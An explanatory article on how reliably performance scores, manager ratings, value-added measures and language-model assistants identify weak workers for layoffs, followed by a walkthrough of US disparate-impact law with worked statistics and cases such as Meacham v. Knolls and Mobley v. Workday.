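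These figures assume that luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next. If the same harsh manager rates a worker for five years, the average still reflects that harshness but looks well documented. Old scores may also describe a worker who has since improved.

Many companies will have five years of data on some people and one year on others. Suppose two workers both average 87, one over one year and the other over five. The formula puts the first worker's expected true level at 93.5 and the second's at 89.2, so the newer worker is probably better, but a ranking by raw average treats them as equal. Shrinking every score toward the average before ranking would correct this, and it would also make new staff harder to lay off, since a short record is rarely enough to show that someone is bad.

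### Value-added scores for teachers

Schools provide the best direct evidence on how well scores identify the weakest workers. Pupils take standardised tests every year, and American districts have mostly laid off teachers by seniority, so researchers can examine what would have happened if districts had used scores instead.

The usual score for teachers is value-added. A statistical model predicts each pupil's test result from earlier results and, often, family background. A teacher's value-added is roughly the average amount by which their pupils' results exceed the predictions.

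The 0.5 in the example above is realistic for one year of such data. *Analysis of the stability of teacher-level growth scores* (2016) found that at least half of the variation in a closely related score in a Nevada school district came from random or unstable causes. Lash, Makkonen and colleagues, who wrote the paper, doubted that even an average over several years was reliable enough for dismissing teachers.

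Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang calculated how often value-added scores would misclassify teachers, first in a 2010 report for the US Department of Education and later in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*. They put typical amounts of variation among upper elementary pupils, classes and teachers into the formulas for the scores, rather than following real teachers. A comparison with the average teacher would be wrong about 35% of the time with one year of data and 25% with three.

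With three years of data, about one in four truly average teachers would be wrongly identified as different from average, and about one in four teachers who differed by a meaningful amount would be missed. The error rates are lower across all teachers, at about 10% with three years of data and 20% with one, because noise rarely misplaces the very good or very bad. But a layoff cutoff has to fall among teachers of similar performance, so the higher rates matter more for those near it.

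The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) warned that value-added scores for teachers have large standard errors even with several years of data, which makes rankings unstable. More years of data do not help where a model undervalues teachers of certain kinds of pupil, because the bias recurs each year. The statement also noted that most studies attribute only 1% to 14% of the variation in pupils' test scores to teachers.

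Teachers can have a large effect on pupils' scores even if they account for only 1% to 14% of the variance. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, a teacher one standard deviation better than average would raise a whole class's scores by 0.1 to 0.37 standard deviations, which is a lot for one teacher in one year. But scoring a teacher still requires separating that effect from a great deal of variation unrelated to the teacher.

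Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff, economists whose work had done much to popularise value-added, replied in *Discussion of the American Statistical Association's Statement (2014) on Using Value-Added Models* (2014) that newer evidence had answered the worry about bias. In their own research on New York, when a teacher with high value-added moved into a school, results in that grade rose by about as much as the score predicted. Pupils of such teachers also earned more as adults.

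Researchers dispute whether those moves are a fair test, because a school that attracts a good teacher may also be getting better-prepared pupils. In an analysis of North Carolina data that adjusts for this, the variance of the bias is perhaps 10–35% of the variance of teachers' real effects. A bias of that size is moderate and would not make the scores useless.

The two sides were closer on layoffs than their argument suggests. Nearly all the favourable evidence comes from places where little depended on the scores, and Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff agreed that more research was needed on whether the scores would remain as informative once jobs depended on them. Teachers who know they could lose their jobs over test results may drill pupils for the test, or cheat. Some districts used the scores in job decisions anyway, and teachers in Houston sued their district.

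### Seniority lists and score lists

In *Teacher Layoffs* (2011), Donald Boyd, Hamilton Lankford, Susanna Loeb and colleagues simulated a 5% cut in the salary bill for New York City's fourth- and fifth-grade teachers. The city would have had to lay off about 7% of these teachers if it chose the newest, but about 5% if it chose those with the lowest value-added, who earned more on average. Only about 13% of the teachers selected by seniority would also have been selected by value-added. The typical teacher selected by value-added was less effective than the typical teacher selected by seniority, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in pupils' results.

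A similar comparison from Washington State uses real layoff notices. In Education Next's *Managing the Teacher Workforce* (2011), Dan Goldhaber and Roddy Theobald examined 1,717 teachers who received notices in 2008–09. Most kept their jobs, largely because of federal stimulus money, but the notices show whom the districts had chosen to lay off. About 80% of the recipients had worked in their district for two years or less. Once the researchers controlled for seniority and qualifications, teachers' value-added scores were almost unrelated to who received a notice.

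The researchers could calculate value-added for only 145 of the teachers who received layoff notices. They ranked the teachers in each district by a score that combined all available years, and simulated laying off the lowest-scoring teachers until the savings at least matched those from the actual notices. This took 132 layoffs, and only 23 of those teachers had received notices. Pupils' results differed between the two groups by about 0.20 standard deviations, or two and a half to three and a half months of learning.

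Black pupils were far more likely than others to have a teacher who received an actual layoff notice, but only slightly more likely to have a teacher on the simulated list. Seniority rules most affect schools and classrooms where new teachers are concentrated, so a rule that looks neutral between teachers affected some groups of pupils more than others.

The gap in pupils' results may be overstated because the simulation uses the same score to pick teachers and to measure how bad they are. Some teachers are at the bottom through bad luck, which would not recur with next year's class. If the scores were not shrunk toward the average and had a reliability of 0.5, about half the gap would be luck. Goldhaber himself told Fox News, in *Study questions seniority based teacher layoffs*, that value-added was less accurate for teachers with short careers, who are the first to go under seniority-based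 layoffs.

### Charlotte-Mecklenburg's actual layoffs

A better test would use one set of data to choose which teachers to lay off, lay them off, and then measure how later pupils did without them. Kraft (2015), in *Teacher Layoffs, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement*, came close to this by studying the Charlotte-Mecklenburg district in North Carolina, which laid off more than 1,000 teachers in 2009 and 2010. The state bans collective bargaining, so no union contract required the district to lay off teachers by seniority.

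Officials decided how many posts each school would lose, principals named the subjects or grades to cut, and the personnel department chose the individuals. It selected teachers without tenure first, starting with those whom a principal had rated below standard. The district did not calculate test-based scores, so they played no part. Of the teachers whose average rating was below standard, 58% lost their jobs, compared with 4% of other teachers.

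The district also considered money and convenience when choosing whom to lay off. In 2009 it let go almost every retired teacher it had rehired, 140 in all, because they were drawing both a salary and a pension. Principals had rated this group two-thirds of a standard deviation above the district average.

Kraft measured the effect on pupils by comparing grades within the same school. If a school lost a fourth-grade teacher but no fifth-grade teacher, Kraft compared the children moving up into fourth grade with those moving up into fifth. The two groups had similar earlier results, so which grade lost a teacher did not seem to depend on the pupils.

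On average, the layoffs had little clear effect on maths results in the affected grades, but the effect depended a good deal on which teachers were laid off. Losing a teacher at the 75th percentile of value-added, rather than one at the 25th, lowered the next year's maths results by 0.11 standard deviations. The same gap in principals' ratings lowered them by 0.05. One more year of seniority made a difference of 0.002, which could easily be chance. Value-added and principals' ratings each still predicted the effect when Kraft included both, so they seem to measure partly different things.

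Kraft calculated value-added from the years before the layoffs and judged the results on pupils tested afterwards, which avoids the circularity in the simulations. But the estimates are imprecise. When a stricter version compared each pupil only with their own results in other years, the estimates stayed about the same size, but chance became a more plausible explanation. Neither measure made much difference in reading. The comparison also leaves out any effect on the whole school, such as damage to morale.

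Kraft then simulated other rules for the same district. The 2010 results are the clearest, since the retired teachers had gone by then.

| Rule, 2010 | Layoffs needed for the same saving | Principals' average rating of those selected | Average maths value-added of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the district did | 398 | −0.92 | −0.063 |
| Newest first | 425 | −0.75 | −0.018 |
| Lowest ratings first | 372 | −1.35 | −0.055 |
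| Lowest value-added first | 351 | −0.33 | −0.087 |
| Ratings and value-added combined | 371 | −1.31 | −0.155 |

The ratings are in standard deviations of all teachers' ratings, and value-added is in standard deviations of pupils' results. The selected groups come from simulations that fixed the number of layoffs in each school, while the first column comes from a simulation that fixed the total saving.

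A rule based on value-added alone would have selected teachers whom principals rated higher than those who actually lost their jobs. Value-added scores were also available for only about 2,400 of some 8,700 teachers, mostly because the state did not test every grade and subject. A rule restricted to those teachers has to include higher-scoring ones to fill each school's layoffs, which is probably why the combined rule selects teachers with even lower value-added than this rule does. An employer that can measure only a quarter of its staff will face the same problem, and laying off only the people it can measure would be unfair to them.

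### How much of a rating is about the rater

Most workers have no equivalent of value-added, and their score is some version of a manager's opinion. In Kraft's data, principals' ratings correlated at 0.27 with maths value-added and 0.19 with reading, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.27, about 20 of the 100 lowest-rated people in a group of 1,000 would also be among the 100 lowest on value-added, compared with 10 by chance alone. This is a weak match for two measures of how well the same person does the same job, even though noise in both measures lowers the correlation and a principal also sees things that a maths test cannot.

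Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff (2000), in *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings*, broke ratings down into their sources using two sets of data, on 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers rated themselves on the same aspects. Because each manager had several ratings, the researchers could separate what the raters agreed on from what was peculiar to one rater.

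Individual raters' peculiarities accounted for 62% of the variation in one set of ratings and 53% in the other. The performance of the person being rated accounted for 21% and 25%. Most of the rest was random error.

These ratings were for training and development, and bosses may rate more carefully, or more politically, when pay and jobs are at stake. The rater's share also combines harshness toward everyone with dislike of particular workers, and the two affect layoffs differently. A boss's harshness toward everyone cancels out if the company ranks only that boss's team, but it badly distorts a company-wide ranking. A boss's dislike of one worker distorts both kinds of ranking.

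Supervisors' ratings alone are somewhat more reliable. A 1996 review by Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Deniz Ones and Frank Schmidt estimated the agreement between two supervisors rating the same worker at 0.52, almost exactly the reliability in the cut-line example. The US federal formula adds up three years of ratings, which would improve reliability considerably if three different supervisors gave them, but much less if one supervisor gave them all.

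Ratings are also of little use when nearly everyone gets the same one. *Combining Multiple Performance Measures* cites evidence from large American school districts that rated teachers as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, where on average more than 99% were rated satisfactory. A rating like that singles out fewer than one worker in a hundred, so a company laying off ten in every hundred would need another way to choose at least nine of them.

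### Forced ranking year after year

Some companies counter generous ratings with a forced distribution and dismiss the people in the lowest category every year. General Electric made the practice famous under Jack Welch.

In the example with a reliability of 0.5, the lowest-scoring tenth of workers score about 17.5 points below average, and their expected true level is half as far below, at 8.8 points. Replacing them with average recruits in the first round raises the company's average by a tenth of 8.8 points, or about 0.9, on a scale where most people are between 90 and 110.

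The second round is less accurate. Many of the weakest people have left, so the remaining staff differ less from one another, but the ratings are as noisy as before. If recruits vary as much as the original staff did, the reliability of the ratings drops from 0.50 to about 0.47 after one round. Managers must fill the same quota each year, even though fewer workers are weak enough to belong in it.

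Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith (2005) simulated many years of forced ranking and dismissal in *Forced Distribution Rating Systems and the Improvement of Workforce Potential*. They varied the share of people dismissed, the reliability of the ratings, the number of people who left voluntarily and how well the company chose replacements. Forced ranking improved the simulated workforces, mostly in the first several years. The improvement was larger when companies dismissed more people and fewer left voluntarily.

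The simulation models only sorting, so it leaves out the cost of recruiting, the loss of experience and any change in how people behave. For example, staff who know that someone on the team must be dismissed each year have a reason not to help each other. These omissions all make the policy look better than it otherwise would, and they matter more in the later years, when the gains from sorting are small.

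### Language models as raters

If polls of managers are roughly right, managers already ask ChatGPT and similar assistants whom to lay off. As of 2026, no published experiment appears to have given language models realistic staff records, had them choose people for a layoff, and checked the choices against how those people later performed. No one appears to have independently tested the accuracy of a commercial layoff tool either. Claims that these systems identify the weakest workers well or badly are therefore guesses for now.

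The order in which a language model reads appraisals may affect how it ranks workers. In a related task, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had language models compare two chatbot answers and then swapped the order of the answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time, and GPT-3.5 only 46%. Those models are long out of date, and current ones may be much more consistent. But a manager who pastes in ten appraisals still has to put one of them first, and few will try a second order to see whether the list changes.

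The closest evidence on differences between groups comes from hiring. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three language models that match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in 11%. These were search models rather than chat assistants, and a layoff file contains far more about a person than a name. The result does not show how a 2026 assistant would treat an appraisal, but researchers could easily test this by changing the names on appraisals.

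A proper test of a layoff assistant would run the same request many times on the same files, shuffle the order of the employees and reword the question. It would also change one fact at a time, such as a name, an age or a spell of parental leave, and count how often the person's place on the list changed. None of this requires access to the model's internals, and a large employer could do it in an afternoon.

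An assistant could pass the test by returning the same ten names in a hundred runs out of a hundred, and the list could still be inaccurate because it repeats the noise in the appraisals. If half of the variation in those appraisals comes from the rater, reading them with perfect consistency removes none of it. Consistency might even hide the rater's influence, because a manager may doubt a colleague's grudge more readily than the same grudge in a neat summary.

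Accuracy is harder to test, for both language models and commercial tools, because a company never sees how the people it laid off would have performed. One solution is to score everyone, withhold the scores from managers, and check a year later whether low scorers did worse. Vendors with hundreds of clients are well placed to run such studies. A buyer who is told that a tool is accurate should ask what it predicted accurately and in what kind of job.

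Teachers are an imperfect guide to other workers. A warehouse scanner logs thousands of items a week, so a picking rate could be much more reliable than a score based on one class of 25 children. Lawyers and product managers have no standard measure of output, so software that ranks them probably relies on managers' opinions, or on activity data that nobody has shown to be linked to performance.

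### Scores against the alternatives

Defenders of scores reply that every method makes mistakes. One speaker at a 2015 panel, quoted by the American Statistical Association (2015), argued that requiring evaluations to be free of mistakes would rule out all evaluation, and that value-added should be compared with other ways of judging teachers. This argument is incomplete but correct. A company that has to cut 100 jobs must choose the people somehow, and choosing by a score is better than choosing by date of hire if the score identifies 47 of the weakest workers and date of hire identifies 15.

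Seniority does badly in that comparison because, although a start date is almost perfectly reliable, it is not a very valid measure of how well someone teaches after the first few years of a career. Kraft's results suggest that if a district already knows its teachers' ratings and value-added scores, knowing their seniority adds almost nothing to its estimate of the effect of losing them.

But seniority rules also serve purposes other than measuring performance. Kraft notes that they were widely adopted in American teachers' contracts from the 1970s to prevent discrimination and favouritism. They also protect people who have built their lives around a job, and an employer or a legislature may reasonably value that protection for its own sake. A study of test results cannot measure its value.

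Managers' judgement identifies weak workers better than its reliability would suggest. In 2010, Charlotte-Mecklenburg's officials selected weaker teachers for layoffs than a seniority rule would have, without using any test-based score. Judgement and scores also seem to work better together than alone. Kraft cites an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen principals value-added scores for teachers they already knew. Those principals then made somewhat better personnel decisions than principals without the scores.

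Whichever method an employer picks, it still has to decide how much weight to give small differences in score. In the company with a reliability of 0.5, if two colleagues are one point apart, the chance that the higher scorer is the better worker is 53%. At five points it is 64%, and at ten points, a full standard deviation, it is 76%. The score can separate the bottom of the list from the middle, but it is almost no help in choosing between the last person cut and the first person kept. An employer could treat everyone within a few points of the cutoff as tied and choose among them by length of service, by asking for volunteers, or by looking more closely at their work.

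## Testing a layoff list for discrimination under US law

A US employer can legally lay off a good worker because of a noisy score. No general federal rule requires private companies to choose accurately, so a worker who challenges a layoff usually has to show that the employer discriminated or violated a more specific right.

One way to challenge a layoff list is to prove disparate treatment, meaning that the employer treated someone worse because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. That is difficult when a manager cut everyone below a certain score. A disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent, so it is better suited to challenging a layoff score.

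### The steps of a disparate-impact claim

The disparate-impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with performing the jobs. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers, holding that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Title VII is the main federal law against job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

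In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made disparate-impact claims harder to win by requiring workers to disprove the employer's business justification. Congress reversed that part of the ruling with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that is hostile to the doctrine, sets out the procedure that has applied since the Act.

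The worker first names a particular employment practice. "The company ranked us by yearly output" is specific enough, but "the layoff hurt women" is too vague. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the 1991 Act lets a court treat the whole process as one practice. That could help a worker challenge a model whose inputs nobody can separate. With a simple points formula, the worker would normally have to identify the part that caused the harm.

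The worker must then show, usually with statistics, that the practice caused a disparity between groups. If the worker succeeds, the employer must prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. For example, a company that ranked programmers by messages sent would need some evidence that the count accurately reflected their work.

Even if the employer proves this, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it. If the employer ranked workers by yearly output, one possible alternative is to rank them by output per week worked. A worker who wins can get back pay and reinstatement, but compensatory and punitive damages are available under the 1991 Act only for intentional discrimination.

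### Twenty women among 100 layoffs

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 100 of them women, and lays off 100 people, 20 of them women. It keeps 80 of its 100 women (80%) and 820 of its 900 men (91.1%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.88.

That ratio passes the four-fifths rule, the best-known test for disparate impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate. The guidelines cover decisions to retain staff as well as to hire them.

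The layoff rates look much worse. The company laid off 20% of the women and 8.9% of the men, so a woman was 2.25 times as likely to lose her job. Women made up a tenth of the staff, and a random draw of 100 people would include 10 women on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far such draws typically stray from the average, is:

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 900/999) = 2.85

The list has 10 more women than expected, a gap of 3.5 standard deviations. Random selection would produce 20 or more women about once in 900 draws. In two 1977 cases, the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as reason to doubt that chance was responsible, and courts have used that benchmark ever since.

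The two tests disagree because the four-fifths rule measures the size of the gap in retention rates. When a company keeps most of its staff, both rates are high and their ratio stays near one. This company would not fail the rule until it had laid off 27 of the 100 women, six standard deviations above the expected number. If it laid off only 20 people, all of them women, it would keep 80% of its women and 100% of its men, and would still pass with a ratio of exactly 0.8.

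The standard-deviation test measures how surprising the result would be if selection were random, and this depends heavily on the number of people. A company one-tenth the size, with 10 women among 100 staff, might lay off 10 people, two of them women. The retention rates and the ratio of 0.88 would be the same, but the gap would be only 1.1 standard deviations, so chance could easily explain it.

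A small layoff can also fail the four-fifths rule by chance. If a team of 10 men and 10 women loses four women and one man, the ratio of women's to men's retention rates is 0.67, but the gap is only 1.5 standard deviations. Under the guidelines, a difference that fails the rule may not count as adverse impact if it involves few people. One that passes can still count if it is significant, so an employer that reports only a passing ratio has not done the whole test.

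### Choosing the pool

The result can also change completely depending on which workers are compared. Suppose the same company has two divisions and ranks the workers in each one separately.

| Pool | Staff | Women | People laid off | Women laid off | Layoff rate, women | Layoff rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 5% |
| Customer support | 200 | 60 | 60 | 18 | 30% | 30% |
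| Whole company | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 8.9% |

Within each division, men and women lost their jobs at the same rate. The expected number of women laid off is 2 in engineering and 18 in support, for a total of 20, so the gap of 3.5 standard deviations disappears. The disparity comes from the decision to cut support more deeply, not from the scores. A woman in support could still challenge that decision, but the employer might justify it by showing that customers were making fewer calls.

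Company-wide figures can also hide a disparity within a department. If all 100 layoffs fell in engineering and included 10 of its 40 women, the company as a whole would still have laid off a tenth of its women and a tenth of its men. Yet engineering would have laid off 25% of its women and under 12% of its men, a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations. The sensible pool is everyone the challenged practice could have selected. Dividing that pool further can hide a real pattern, because small groups rarely produce a significant result on their own, but an analyst can avoid this by adding up the expected and actual numbers of women laid off across the groups.

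### Meacham v. Knolls

The leading Supreme Court case on layoff scores, *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), concerned age discrimination and a scoring system that needed no software. Knolls ran a nuclear laboratory for the US government, which ordered it to shrink its workforce for the 1996 fiscal year. About 100 people took a buyout, and Knolls used the scores to choose about 30 others to lay off.

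Managers at the Knolls laboratory scored their subordinates on performance, flexibility and critical skills. The performance score used each worker's two most recent appraisals. For flexibility, managers judged whether the worker's skills would be useful in other assignments and whether the worker could retrain. For critical skills, they judged how important the worker's skills were to the laboratory and how easily it could find them elsewhere. Knolls added points for years of service and used the totals to decide whom to lay off.

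Of the 31 salaried employees the employer laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old, the age at which the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) begins to protect workers. Twenty-eight of them sued. Their statistical expert found that the scores for flexibility and critical skills, which gave managers the most discretion, were the most strongly linked to who lost their jobs. The expert also calculated how likely such a lopsided result was to occur by chance, using more than one pool of employees.

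| Pool | Aged 40 or over, laid off | Under 40, laid off | Ratio of retention rates | Expert's odds of a chance result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245 workers in the ranking | 30 of 179 (16.8%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 0.85 | 1 in 1,260 |
| All 2,063 salaried workers | 30 of 1,203 (2.5%) | 1 of 860 (0.1%) | 0.98 | 1 in 348,000 |

A third analysis, which compared workers within sections of the company, put the odds of the result arising by chance at 1 in 6,639. The four-fifths rule does not formally cover age, but Knolls would have passed it with either pool. Adding workers who were never at risk of layoff made the evidence of discrimination appear weaker when measured by the ratio but stronger when measured by the odds, although the layoff list was the same.

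The jury rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but found that the process had an unlawful disparate impact. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2004, partly because Knolls could have used a procedure with better safeguards against managers' subjective judgement.

While the case was still pending, the Supreme Court changed the test in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). *Smith* concerned a pay plan that gave proportionately larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, who tended to be younger. The court confirmed that workers can bring disparate-impact claims over age, but gave employers an easier defence than they have under Title VII. An employer is not liable if it used a "reasonable factor other than age", even if another method would have served it equally well and hurt fewer older workers. The officers lost because the plan was reasonable and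 because they had not identified a specific practice within it that caused the harm.

The appeals court reconsidered *Meacham* under this test and ruled for Knolls in 2006 because the employees had not proved that the scoring was unreasonable. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the employer must instead prove that its factor was reasonable, because the statute lists reasonable factors as an exemption. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Knolls had met that burden.

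As the court noted, the burden of proof makes little difference when the reason for a factor is plain. It matters more when the reason is obscure. A company that bought a score from a vendor and cannot explain why the model ranked people as it did could have trouble proving that the score was reasonable. In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, issued a regulation listing considerations relevant to reasonableness, including how accurately the employer defined the factor, whether it trained managers to apply it, how far it limited their discretion, and whether it checked the effect on older workers.

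### Karlo and workers over 50

Comparing everyone aged 40 or over with everyone under 40 can miss discrimination against the oldest staff. Suppose a company employs 100 people under 40, 100 in their forties and 100 aged 50 or over, and lays off 10, 2 and 18 of them respectively. The layoff rate is 10% both for workers under 40 and for those aged 40 or over. But workers aged 50 or over lose their jobs at three times the rate of everyone younger, a gap of about 3.3 standard deviations.

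In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware allowed claims based on subgroups of workers over 40. The company had laid off about 100 salaried employees in 2009, giving managers broad discretion over whom to choose, and the plaintiffs alleged a disparate impact on workers aged 50 and over. The court reasoned that the ADEA prohibits discrimination because of age, not because of membership in the over-40 group, so a policy that hurts workers in their fifties can be discriminatory even if workers in their forties do well.

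Three other federal appeals courts had earlier refused to allow subgroup claims, mainly because they worried that a plaintiff could always find some age at which the figures looked bad. The worry has some basis, since an analyst who tries five independent cutoffs, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 23% chance of at least one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, would require each of the five results to meet a 1% threshold. The 3.3 standard deviations in the example would pass easily. The trial judge in *Karlo* had excluded the plaintiffs' expert partly for not making this correction, but the appeals court thought the omission affected how much weight the evidence deserved, not whether a jury could hear it.

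### The age lists in severance offers

Laid-off workers sometimes receive the figures they need for this calculation with their severance offer. Many employers pay severance only to workers who sign away their right to sue. The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 sets conditions on waivers of age claims by workers aged 40 or over. An employer that makes the offer to a group must give them 45 days to consider it and 7 days after signing to change their minds.

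The employer must also describe the unit from which it chose and any eligibility factors. It must list the job titles and ages of everyone it selected, and the ages of everyone in the same job classification or unit it did not select. EEOC regulations require exact ages rather than bands such as "40 to 50", so a worker can test a cutoff of 50 as well as one of 40. If the employer leaves this information out, the waiver does not bar an age claim. Under *Oubre v. Entergy Operations* (1998), the worker can sue without first returning the severance pay.

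The list contains no selection scores and nothing about sex, race, disability or leave. The employer decides how to draw the unit, though that decision can be challenged. A company that offers no severance, or asks for no waiver, does not have to produce a list. Still, the list is useful because a worker can enter a few hundred ages into a spreadsheet in an evening, and most people can't do that much with any other part of a private layoff.

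### Leave as a negative factor

Protected leave requires a different analysis. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for reasons such as a new child or a serious illness. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* explains that employers may not use this leave as a "negative factor" in any employment decision, including a layoff. A worker whose leave counted against them can therefore have a claim without showing that people who took leave fared worse as a group.

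For a score based on output, the most direct evidence would come from recalculating it as output per week worked. Suppose someone ranked 940th out of 1,000 because 12 weeks of leave had lowered their total, and the company laid off everyone ranked below 900th. If the recalculated score would have ranked them 700th, they probably lost the job because of the leave. If it would have ranked them only 930th, the employer has a good defense. An employee on leave has no greater right to keep a job than one who stayed at work, but federal regulations require the employer to prove that it would have laid the person off anyway.

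Courts disagree about whether workers fired after taking protected leave must prove the employer's motive. In *Bachelder v. America West Airlines* (2001), which involved an employee fired under an attendance policy, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a worker need prove only that the leave was a negative factor in the decision to fire them, whatever the employer intended. Other courts often treat such a dismissal as retaliation, which requires evidence of motive. The first approach suits automated scores much better, because software that adds up output has no motive and the manager reading the total may not know about the leave.

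In *Pagel v. TIN Inc.* (2012), the federal appeals court in Chicago explained that an employer may have to adjust its performance standards to avoid penalising absence on protected leave, but does not have to lower them for the time an employee is actually at work. That supports dividing output by weeks worked, but it is less helpful to someone who is slow for the first two months after returning from leave.

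Disability claims can also succeed without group statistics. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars selection criteria that screen out even one person because of a disability, unless the employer shows the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Meta plaintiffs rely on both statutes. They would still have to prove that Meta used the scores they describe, which the company denies.

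### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor's liability

Most employers that rank staff with software will buy it from a vendor. The main case on whether the vendor can be liable is *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns hiring, not layoffs. Derek Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's recruitment platform rejected him for more than 100 positions, sometimes within minutes or in the middle of the night. He and the other plaintiffs claim that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

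Workday does not employ these applicants, but federal discrimination law counts an employer's agents as employers. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case in California, has allowed the claims to proceed on that basis. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. The court did not accept that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates.

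The same reasoning could apply to layoffs, since choosing whom to let go is also traditionally the employer's job. A vendor whose product ranks staff and recommends a cutoff would face a much greater risk of liability than one that supplies a dashboard of sales figures. No ruling in *Mobley* has extended the theory to layoffs.

Two decisions from June and July 2026 bear more closely on layoffs. In June, Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that the alleged design and operation of the tools in California sufficiently linked the claims to the state. Butzel's *AI on the Layoff List* (2026) says this reasoning covered applicants living elsewhere. Lin also let an ADA claim proceed on the theory that the software screened someone out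 using proxies for disability, including patterns consistent with medical leave. This theory closely resembles the complaint about output totals in a layoff. The rulings let the claims proceed but do not establish that the software discriminated.

In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That question doesn't affect people challenging a layoff, because they were employees, and employees can already bring such claims under *City of Jackson*.

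Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for applicants over 40 to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November 2026 in which Workday tries to break up that group and prevent wider class actions. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, that each customer switches on and configures the features separately, and that recruiters make the decisions. A hearing on both filings is set for 9 March 2027.

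Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. But these are the normal results of applying for a job, so a useful comparison would need rejection rates by age at both sets of employers. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data disclosed in the case did not include it. The effect of age is easier to study in a layoff, because the employer knows the age of everyone in the pool and who lost their job.

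Another ruling could make vendors' and employers' own tests harder to obtain. Butzel reports that in May 2026 the court refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the testing and used the results to give legal advice. Butzel tells employers to run their audits through lawyers for the same reason. The advice is sound for employers, but it lets a company find a disparity in its layoff list and keep the finding from the people on it. Those workers would have to obtain the underlying records and repeat the analysis themselves.

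### The federal retreat

Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give such enforcement low priority. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the EEOC planned to close pending complaints based solely on disparate impact. People challenging AI may have lost little in practice so far. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the agency had not brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI, although it had filed a brief supporting Mobley.

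On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion concluding that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact is unconstitutional. The office would treat a disparity as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination, not as grounds for liability by itself. Under its reading, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists.

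Almost any layoff score would pass that test, because an employer could call a ranking of workers by keystrokes "helpful" without showing that it predicts anything. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, whose stated purposes include restoring the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*.

The opinion's best argument is about how employers react to the risk of a lawsuit, and it relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. A company that finds too many women on its layoff list and replaces some of them with men only to improve the ratio would have the same problem.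 Testing the criteria before compiling a final list is safer, as is correcting a fault, such as a failure to adjust for leave, for everyone it affects.

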